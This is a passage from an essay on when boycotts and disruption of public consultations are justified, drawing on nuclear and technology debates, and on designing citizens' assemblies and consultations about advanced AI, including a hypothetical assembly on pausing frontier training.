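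The titles of four case-study chapters in Hendriks's *The Politics of Public Deliberation* (2011) describe deliberation as "wasted" on container deposits, "digested" on gene technology, "over-protected" on consumer policy and "tested" on diagnostics. "Over-protected" suggests a danger opposite to the one in Sydney. Organisers may shield citizens from interest groups so well that the groups have little reason to care about the result.

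A company with a lot to lose may have a selfish motive for calling a briefing biased and still be right. Organisers therefore have to check the complaint as well as the motive.

### Fung's conditions, applied to a walkout and a blockade

Fung, who teaches at Harvard, asked when people who believe in deliberation may stop relying on persuasion. He rejected two extreme answers. Someone who only ever argues, even with opponents who refuse to listen, is a "wishful-thinking" fool, while someone who uses any available means until society is just has no deliberative ethics at all. Fung took civil disobedience as his model and proposed four conditions:

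- Fidelity: activists aim for better deliberation within the existing political system, and tolerate some bad results.
- Charity: they assume that the other side will discuss the matter in good faith until it proves otherwise.
- Exhaustion: they first make reasonable efforts to persuade people and to set up a fair discussion.
- Proportionality: the more firmly opponents reject deliberation, the more pressure activists may use.

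Fung's main example is the occupation of Harvard's administrative offices in 2001. Students and workers wanted higher pay for the lowest-paid staff. An earlier committee of three administrators and five professors had heard testimony from students and workers but given them no seats, and had found the university's pay fair. The protesters had also held dozens of meetings with administrators. They occupied the offices for 21 days, after which Harvard appointed a new committee that included four students and three union members. The new committee concluded that pay and contracting practices fell short of those of a good employer. Fung thinks some coercion was probably necessary, although he admits that the protesters mainly wanted higher wages, not better deliberation.

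The walkout from the French debate on new reactors in 2023 meets these conditions fairly well. The anti-nuclear groups had joined and argued their case for almost three months, which satisfies fidelity and charity. The Senate then voted without waiting for the debate to end, which was good evidence that it did not intend to listen. Before leaving, the groups might have asked the organisers to suspend the debate, so it is less certain that they met the exhaustion condition. But their response was mild, since they withdrew only themselves and everyone else could carry on.

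Shouting down the Cigéo meeting at Bure in 2013 is harder to justify. Opponents had partly exhausted their other options, since 44 associations had already asked the president for a postponement. The protesters could also argue that the state had lost the benefit of the doubt in 2006, when parliament chose deep disposal despite the interest in surface storage at an earlier debate. But they stopped the first meeting before any discussion had begun, and some of them wanted a referendum rather than a better discussion.

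The Bure blockade fails most clearly on proportionality. Parliament had closed the question, but the protesters put pressure on a commission that could not reopen it and on neighbours who had come to listen. At Harvard, by contrast, the protesters interrupted the work of the administration that had refused their demand. A defender could answer that the blockade led to a fairer forum, because the organisers then added a citizens' conference. This is a serious point, but the organisers could have added the conference without losing the meeting, and the good result does not show that milder pressure would have failed.

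Whether a refusal is justified depends on its circumstances as well as its type. The Sydney companies only walked out, but the organisers had already made changes for them, and they had access to ministers. They were avoiding a discussion more than trying to improve one. Blocking the entrance to a secret meeting could meet Fung's conditions if the meeting's members had refused every request to open it, since no member of the public would lose a chance to speak.

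Fung addressed his conditions to people who value deliberation. Where there is no feasible way to bring opponents into a fair discussion, he releases activists from these special duties, leaving only the ordinary ethics of politics. If PMO said that it never accepted the special duties, it could not use Fung's argument in its defence, and it would still have to justify what it did to the audience.

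### The case against disruption

Boycotters give up their own chance to speak, and anyone who disagrees with them can still attend. Disrupters take the chance to speak from other people, and a blockade also keeps out those who disagree with it. At Bar-le-Duc, disruption kept even a politician who opposed Cigéo from finishing an explanation of their objections.

A boycott can also harm others. The Sydney jurors, for example, had no companies to question. But people at a public meeting owe each other a chance to be heard, and nobody has a similar duty to contribute expertise to a consultation.

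Disrupters also lack a mandate. French law entitled the public to a debate on Cigéo, and the opponents of the debate were a small minority in the hall at Bure. The applause when the chair gave up on the meeting suggests that more people sympathised, but nobody had authorised the protesters to cancel it on behalf of the region. Even a majority in the hall would have had no right to silence the rest.

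Any group can use the same tactic. If thirty opponents may stop a meeting because they are sure the repository is wrong, thirty nuclear industry employees may stop an anti-nuclear meeting because they are equally sure. Joseph Nye, then dean of Harvard's school of government, asked a related question about the sit-in: what would happen to reasoned discussion if "a right to disrupt" became normal? Fung answered that Harvard did not set wages by reasoned discussion in the first place. That argument works for disrupting an employer, but less well for disrupting a public meeting, where people have come to talk.

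Young's activist would reply that the powerful have already silenced people more thoroughly than any protester can, and that people lose little if they lose a meeting that has no influence. He applies this argument even to formally open consultations. The argument has some force when officials have plainly made the decision already. But residents may want information even if they cannot change the outcome, and a protester who says the meeting is worthless to them is deciding that for them.

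These objections apply mainly to protesters who intend to stop anyone else from speaking. Those who hold up a banner, read a statement for five minutes and then let the meeting continue cause little disruption and add an argument.

### Protest as part of a wider debate

Defenders of protest can also argue that critics judge it on too small a scale. Deliberation takes place across society, in newspapers, streets and parliaments, so an action that spoils one meeting may improve the larger discussion. Young ends by counting demonstrations, sit-ins, songs and cartoons as democratic communication, along with speeches and letters to the editor.

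In *Deliberative Democracy and Justice*, Levinson (2001) describes a protest against the drug industry organised by the Philadelphia chapter of the AIDS campaign group ACT UP. Two members wore jackets and ties because they had a meeting at the US trade representative's office afterwards. Levinson argues that such protests prepare the ground for deliberation by putting neglected issues on the agenda. The early protests in Grenoble may have done the same for nanotechnology, if they helped persuade the French government to hold a national debate.

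This argument supports protest much better than it supports blocking a meeting. ACT UP's members demonstrated and then went in to talk. A loud demonstration outside the hall at Bure could have drawn attention to the same objections while still letting the audience hear the answers. Publicity may also concern the wrong thing. In the Netherlands, press coverage of the critics' withdrawal crowded out most of the debate about food. The people who lose their meeting are harmed immediately, while the benefit to society is uncertain and may go to someone else.

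Some activists would object to the argument for a different reason. Drake, in *Activism, Inclusion, and the Challenges of Deliberative Democracy*, wants democrats to engage with activists on their own terms, instead of valuing protest only for its effect on wider political outcomes. Young did not think theory could remove the conflict between deliberation and activism. She wrote that the two "cannot usually occur together" and advised democrats to affirm both (quoted in Drake 2007, *Group Difference and Institutional Accommodation*). Critics therefore have to choose each time between blocking a meeting and arguing in it, because nobody can argue in a meeting while it is blocked.

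## Designing assemblies and consultations on advanced AI

People who reject a technology outright will probably refuse any process that could approve it. But many of the grievances behind the refusals were about things that organisers or ministers could have changed, such as the question, the evidence or the timing of the decision. Sponsors of assemblies on AI can address some of these in advance, though doing so involves trade-offs, and can prepare for critics who leave anyway.

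### Assemblies on AI so far

Connected by Data (2026), a British group that campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data, has published more than 80 case studies of public participation on AI. Three panels chosen by lottery give an idea of what sponsors have asked citizens to do:

| Panel | Sponsor | Members | Task | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 2024 | The Belgian government, during its presidency of the EU Council | 60 | Say what AI means to them and what they expect from the EU | Inform the European Commission's next AI strategy |
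| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | EPFL AI Center, a university research centre, with the University of Geneva | 40 | Choose the main issues and write proposals | Advise politicians and the wider public |
| Baden-Württemberg, Germany | A university research project funded by the Volkswagen Foundation | 40 | Discuss AI and freedom | Help shape research on AI |

None of them had a particular project or law to approve or reject. The Belgian panel first met a few weeks before the European Parliament's final debate on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, but its task was to help shape a broad vision, according to *The public needs input, and consensus, on how they should shape AI*. Parliament had already passed the act when the members approved their report on 21 April 2024. Press Club Brussels noted that EU policy did not sufficiently reflect some of their concerns, notably deepfakes and AI's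 effect on the environment.

The question was so open that the members could presumably have called for a ban. But their audience, the Commission, had a strategy to make the EU "a world-class hub" for AI, as quoted in Mehr Demokratie's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit*. According to Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, the organisers shared the conclusions with European institutions, which is a weaker commitment than a duty to answer each one.

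The Swiss members chose their own issues, so they had more room to question the technology. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and long-term funding for research. The members thought AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics" and wanted to limit how far AI systems can make decisions by themselves, but they did not ask for a general halt. They could only hope that politicians would receive the proposals well.

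Other exercises have been closer to a government or a company. Taiwan's digital ministry commissioned "Alignment Assemblies" on generative AI to help it write policy and regulation, according to Participedia's *When AI Meets Governance*. In Britain, the company Beam worked with the innovation charity Nesta on a public deliberation about Beam's own tool for transcribing social workers' conversations. Connected by Data's *Data and AI Public Engagement Community of Practice* (2026) reports that 74% of participants agreed that the benefits outweighed the risks. They may well have been right, but critics can easily distrust a result that suits the company. The Swiss proposal to fund research has a milder form of this problem, because the sponsor was a research centre.

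A group that wants to stop AI has little reason to boycott panels like these, because the panels' advice doesn't decide anything the group wants to prevent. Individuals do stay away, though, by ignoring or declining invitations. The Swiss organisers wrote to 7,000 people; 734 answered a questionnaire, and 177 of those were willing to attend for four days. People on the political right made up 11.2% of those who answered but only 6.8% of the volunteers. The organisers partly corrected this by balancing the final group by political orientation. They also asked how people felt about AI, but do not list this among their selection criteria. An assembly on whether to restrict AI would need to balance its members by attitude to AI as well.

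In 2026, participants in a stakeholder assembly recommended a permanent British citizens' assembly on AI and society, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. Others want a global assembly to help set the pace at which companies develop the most powerful systems. If such an assembly had real influence, both AI companies and their critics would have more reason to walk out.

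### Fouju: a village hears a national question

In autumn 2025 a developer consulted people around Fouju, a village of 631 inhabitants south-east of Paris, about what it hoped would be Europe's largest AI campus. Campus IA belongs to the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX, the French public investment bank Bpifrance, and the AI companies Mistral and Nvidia. They want to build about twelve data centres on 70 hectares of farmland for 30 to 50 billion euros. The site would need 1,400 megawatts of electricity, almost as much as the Flamanville reactor produces.

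The developer ran the procedure, a concertation, under two guarantors appointed by the CNDP. In their report, *Bilan de la concertation*, the guarantors Durand and Gillard (2025) describe moderate turnout over six weeks, with 135 people at the opening meeting and 85 at the last. The question of whether to build was formally open, since the developer's file included the option of not building. But the file quickly dismissed smaller, scattered data centres, and the organisers fitted the timetable to the developer's deadlines. The developer planned to apply for environmental permits in December, the same month the guarantors delivered their report.

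Much of what people wanted to discuss could not be settled in Fouju. They disagreed about whether France needed so much computing power, whether AI was a speculative bubble, and whether a campus with mostly foreign shareholders could make the country more independent. The guarantors had recommended a national meeting on these matters, and the developer held a webinar. Participants asked for a national moratorium on data centres and a national debate, preceded by a citizens' convention on digital technology. The guarantors asked the state to respond.

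The developer had to publish a reply within two months, but it could not order a moratorium or organise a national debate. In January 2026 Arnaud Saint-Martin, a local member of parliament who had attended the meetings, asked the government for its position. Assemblée nationale's *Centre de données à Fouju* records that the education minister, standing in for a colleague, welcomed the development of computing infrastructure in France. He added that the law had not required the consultation and that it was up to the developer to draw conclusions from it, but he did not mention the moratorium or the debate.

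The developer signed its grid connection contract on 26 January and decided to continue. In the CNDP's *avis sur la réponse de Campus IA au bilan des garant.e.s* (2026), the guarantors found the developer's answers sufficiently complete for now, but noted that it would publish its environmental studies only when the public inquiry opened. The discovery of a protected bird, the corn bunting, on the site interrupted an inquiry into the local land-use plan and led to changes in the project's boundaries, a more visible effect than the calls for a moratorium had.

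The consultation was still useful for local questions such as noise, water and jobs. But the state had already chosen the site for a fast grid connection, and no one had yet held the national debate that people asked for. Holding that debate first would have been more logical, though investors might have taken the campus to another country in the meantime. An easier remedy would have been for a minister to promise at the opening meeting to answer the national questions in writing. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) similarly proposes that international bodies create "docking points" where they hear and consider the results of public deliberation.

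### What to settle before the first meeting

The sponsor should either let participants recommend against the technology or say at the start that this is no longer possible. "Should we have AI?" is too broad to be very useful, as the organisers of the French nanotechnology debate found with their own subject. A narrower question, such as whether companies may train models above a certain size, can realistically be answered "no". A sponsor that asks such a question may get an answer it does not want. If the sponsor admits that the matter is closed, some critics will boycott the process, but early enough for the organisers to find other speakers.

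A promise not to decide before the report arrives has to cover more than the formal decision. Gordon Brown's remark, the French Senate's vote and Andra's contracts damaged consultations that were still legally open. The sponsor could publish a list of the laws, contracts and announcements it will hold back, with an end date. The drawback is delay, as with South Korea's pause in reactor construction. With AI, delay can also harm the critics' cause, because a government that postpones all its rules leaves existing systems unregulated. The promise should therefore exempt emergencies and basic safety measures.

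Critics will trust the evidence more if they have written part of it. The simplest arrangement is the South Korean one of 2017, in which each camp wrote its own chapter. Agreeing on the main question is harder because there can be only one. If every group has to approve it, the most stubborn can hold up the assembly until it gets its way. To prevent this, an independent chair can decide the wording after a deadline of, say, four weeks and publish the objections. However, any group the chair overrules can then cite that as a reason to leave.

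Independent expertise costs money, and some of that money will fund criticism of the sponsor's policy. The German environmental groups did much of their work unpaid, and the organisers refused them a fairly small sum for a dissenting opinion. An AI assembly could pay every group the same fee for its time and give its members a budget to commission experts themselves. Independent experts may be hard to find because many specialists in the most advanced systems work for the companies that build them.

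Officials may resist these proposals, because those who fear exposing their work to the public and the press are unlikely to volunteer to fund their critics. Connected by Data's *Demand and delivery of public engagement on data and AI* (2026) draws on interviews with eight British civil servants and practitioners, most of whom described a culture of such fear among officials. The group was small, and all of them had worked on public participation, so they may have been readier than most to blame their colleagues' caution.

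Finally, the sponsor should have to reply in writing to each recommendation by a fixed date, saying whether it accepts, amends or rejects it and why. This takes officials' time and makes it embarrassing to reject popular proposals, though the government may still do so. But a government that already knows it will reject a pause in AI development should probably not ask citizens whether they want one, given how the Flemish respondents reacted to an ignored assembly.

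### If critics leave anyway

The organisers should publish the critics' reasons for leaving in full, next to their own reply, and give both to the members. Otherwise the members will learn about the walkout from the news and may suspect that the organisers are hiding something. Publishing the reasons slightly rewards leaving, because it gives the critics publicity without requiring any more work from them. A length limit on the critics' statement would help reduce this reward.

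The members also need to hear the missing position from witnesses. The best substitutes are people who hold that position but do not belong to the groups that left, such as academics, former employees of AI companies or campaigners from other countries. The neutral experts used in South Korea in 2026 were a weaker substitute. If the absent groups disown these witnesses, the organisers should tell the members.

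In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise simulations that replace citizens' participation with an algorithm's version of their views. Much the same objection applies when an organiser has a language model argue the case of an absent organisation. The model can collect what the organisation has published, but its output cannot establish which compromise the organisation would accept.

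Critics should be able to come back until a date shortly before the members start drafting. The South Korean experts who favoured nuclear expansion returned after about two weeks, and some of the other absentees in these cases might have returned too if they could have done so without embarrassment. Groups may leave for the publicity and then return to negotiate again, but organisers can limit this by refusing to reopen stages the assembly has finished.

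Protesters may also try to stop the public sessions. Assembly members can deliberate in a small room, but hearings are more credible if anyone can watch. The organisers could prepare a smaller backup venue with a live stream and reserve seats for journalists and observers from each camp. They should announce this plan before any disruption, so that it looks less like an improvised way to shut out the public. Some people will still complain, with some justification, that the hearing is closed.

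### What is different about AI

Governments have much less control over AI than over reactors they own, because private companies set much of the pace. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement of AI models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang argue that the companies still cannot simply slow down, because each fears its competitors and the American and Chinese governments fear each other.

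Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag, which feeds everyone, only if they all stay at their posts. Each can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and will do so if they expect the others to leave. Nobody prefers the hare, so the hunters need assurance more than coercion. For AI, Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, to serve as a credible witness that everyone is keeping to a slower pace.

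If the comparison to a stag hunt is right, many members of a national assembly might want their country to pause only if others do too. The question put to them should include that option alongside pausing and carrying on. But the comparison may be too optimistic, because a government that thinks it can win a lasting advantage might prefer to carry on even if it trusts all the others to pause.

A global assembly also faces practical problems. According to Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026), work on one was still at the stage of planning how to raise money. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* says that a global process of in-person meetings would be preferable if there were a few years to spare, but that there probably are not. Another Noema essay, *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, suggests that the heads of AI companies may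 be best placed to run a global deliberation, because they can already use their products to question hundreds of millions of people in the same week. That would be fast, but critics would have a strong reason to boycott it. In the Swiss survey, only 10% of respondents had high trust in technology companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 57% for universities.

Evidence about AI also goes out of date faster than evidence about nuclear waste. A briefing on what AI systems can do may be outdated before the members vote. The organisers could date every factual statement and issue a short update before each weekend, checked by one expert from each camp. If the experts disagree, the update should include both versions. Each update is another chance for someone to slant the material, so the updates should add facts without rewriting the chapters. The organisers could also reconvene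 the same members later. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a proposal for randomly selected panels to oversee advanced AI, describes the ability to reconvene quickly as one of the panels' advantages.

Some of the most important evidence is secret. Companies protect the results of internal tests, and publishing the details of a dangerous capability could help someone misuse it. A similar problem led French opponents to boycott the Flamanville debate. One partial solution is to let a few reviewers, including some whom the critics choose, read the confidential material and tell the assembly whether the public summary is fair. The members would still have to trust the reviewers. If a company refuses access, the organisers should tell the members exactly what it withheld.

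Assemblies are also better suited to some tasks than others. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, proposes that they judge how much risk society should accept and later review whether institutions acted legitimately. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, which requires speed, expertise and sometimes secrecy. Officials would respond to emergencies within limits that an assembly had helped to set. This division is sensible, but the categories overlap, because whether a model's behaviour counts as a dangerous incident depends partly on how much risk people will accept.

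### Fake responses and machine summaries

An open written consultation has the opposite problem to a boycott, because someone can make a few people look like many. In October 2023 the British government asked for views on smoking and youth vaping, including whether to restrict disposable vapes. The health department judged 90,835 of the 118,756 responses (76%) to be fraudulent, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), which presents research by Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore.

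Nearly all of these fake responses opposed the restrictions. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions if the department had counted every response. The department excluded the fakes, which left 79.6% in favour, and the government went ahead with a ban.

The fake responses were crude. All but two answered exactly three questions, and none contained written text. The department said such responses did not fit the path a person would take through the form, and that many came in rapid succession from a small number of internet addresses. The study does not say that AI produced them, although The Guardian described them as AI bots. A language model could now write thousands of different, plausible answers, which would be much harder to detect.

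Maani and Gilmore could not check the department's classification because the department refused to release the technical data. Nothing suggests that the department was wrong, but a government that can discard three-quarters of the responses on undisclosed grounds is asking for a lot of trust. An AI ministry could have an independent auditor examine the data in confidence and publish the error rate. It should also separate fake responses from campaign responses, in which real people send a text that somebody else wrote, so that it doesn't dismiss a genuine protest as a bot attack.

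Stricter identity checks would stop many fake responses but also discourage some real people. Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos made this point about every barrier against bots. Officials would do better to use an open consultation to collect arguments rather than as a vote, and to use a random survey or an assembly to find out how many people agree.

Officials will often need AI to read the submissions, as Canada's industry ministry did in 2025. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026) concludes that AI strengthens participation only if it helps governments listen to more people without replacing democratic judgement. In practice, a ministry could:

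- publish the submissions, its instructions to the model and the resulting categories;
- run a second model from another company and have people examine the differences;
- let critics check a random sample, including submissions that the model assigned to no category;
- report rare arguments separately, since a summary of common themes will tend to lose them.

These checks take staff time and reduce the savings from automation. They are worth doing for AI policy because the companies that make the models have an interest in the result.

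### An illustration: 100 people consider a pause

Suppose a country is considering whether to license or pause frontier training, meaning the training of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its parliament sets up an assembly of 100 residents and lets them choose among four options: no new restrictions, a licence for each large training run, an immediate pause until developers meet certain safety conditions, or a pause only if other leading countries join.

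| Month | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Parliament appoints an independent chair. Supporters and opponents of a pause have four weeks to agree on the wording. The government promises not to decide on licensing before it has replied to the report, except in an emergency |
| 2 | The organisers send 20,000 invitations. Each camp writes a chapter and receives the same fee |
| 3 | A lottery selects the members and some reserves, balanced by age, sex, education, region and opinion on a pause |
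| 4 | First weekend: members learn the basics and list what they want to know |
| 5 | Second weekend: members question both camps and vote privately. Ten days later, three groups that favour a pause walk out |
| 6 | Third weekend: members hear replacement witnesses and an update on the evidence |
| 7 | Fourth weekend: members write recommendations and minority opinions, then vote by secret ballot |
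| 8 | The organisers publish the report, with the absent groups' reasons |
| 10 | The government replies to each recommendation |
| 16 | The members meet again to review the reply and any new evidence |

At the Swiss rate, 20,000 letters would produce about 500 volunteers, or five for each seat. That is probably enough to balance the group by opinion, unless the campaigns persuade one side's supporters not to volunteer.

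The three groups leave because the energy ministry has signed a grid contract for a data centre where a company plans to train its next model. They say the government has already decided. They demand that the government cancel the contract and that the organisers remove the licensing option and postpone the next weekend by two months.

The chair publishes the three groups' statement within two days and asks the ministry to explain. The contract does not break the government's promise, which covered only licensing, but the groups have a point, because it gives the company a reason to expect approval. The ministry agrees with the company to add a clause that lets the state withdraw without compensation if parliament votes for a pause. The chair refuses to remove the licensing option, because removing it would let three groups rule out an answer the members might prefer. The chair postpones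 the third weekend by two weeks instead of two months.

The groups' chapter stays in the briefing material. Two researchers who favour a pause but belong to none of the groups agree to testify. One of the groups returns for the third weekend and questions the company's witness. The other two demonstrate outside, and when some protesters enter the hall, the organisers move the hearing to the smaller room they had announced in advance.

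Suppose that 38 members favour an immediate pause in the private vote and 30 favour it at the end. The fall may be due to new evidence, better arguments or the absence of two groups. The organisers cannot separate these causes, but they can publish both votes and ask the members whether they heard a strong enough case for a pause. If many say no, the government should give the result less weight.

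The hardest problem is how to handle the technology during these ten months, because a company could finish training another model before the government replies. The government could require temporary licences until it replies, but opponents of regulation would object, with some justification, that the government had already chosen one of the four options.
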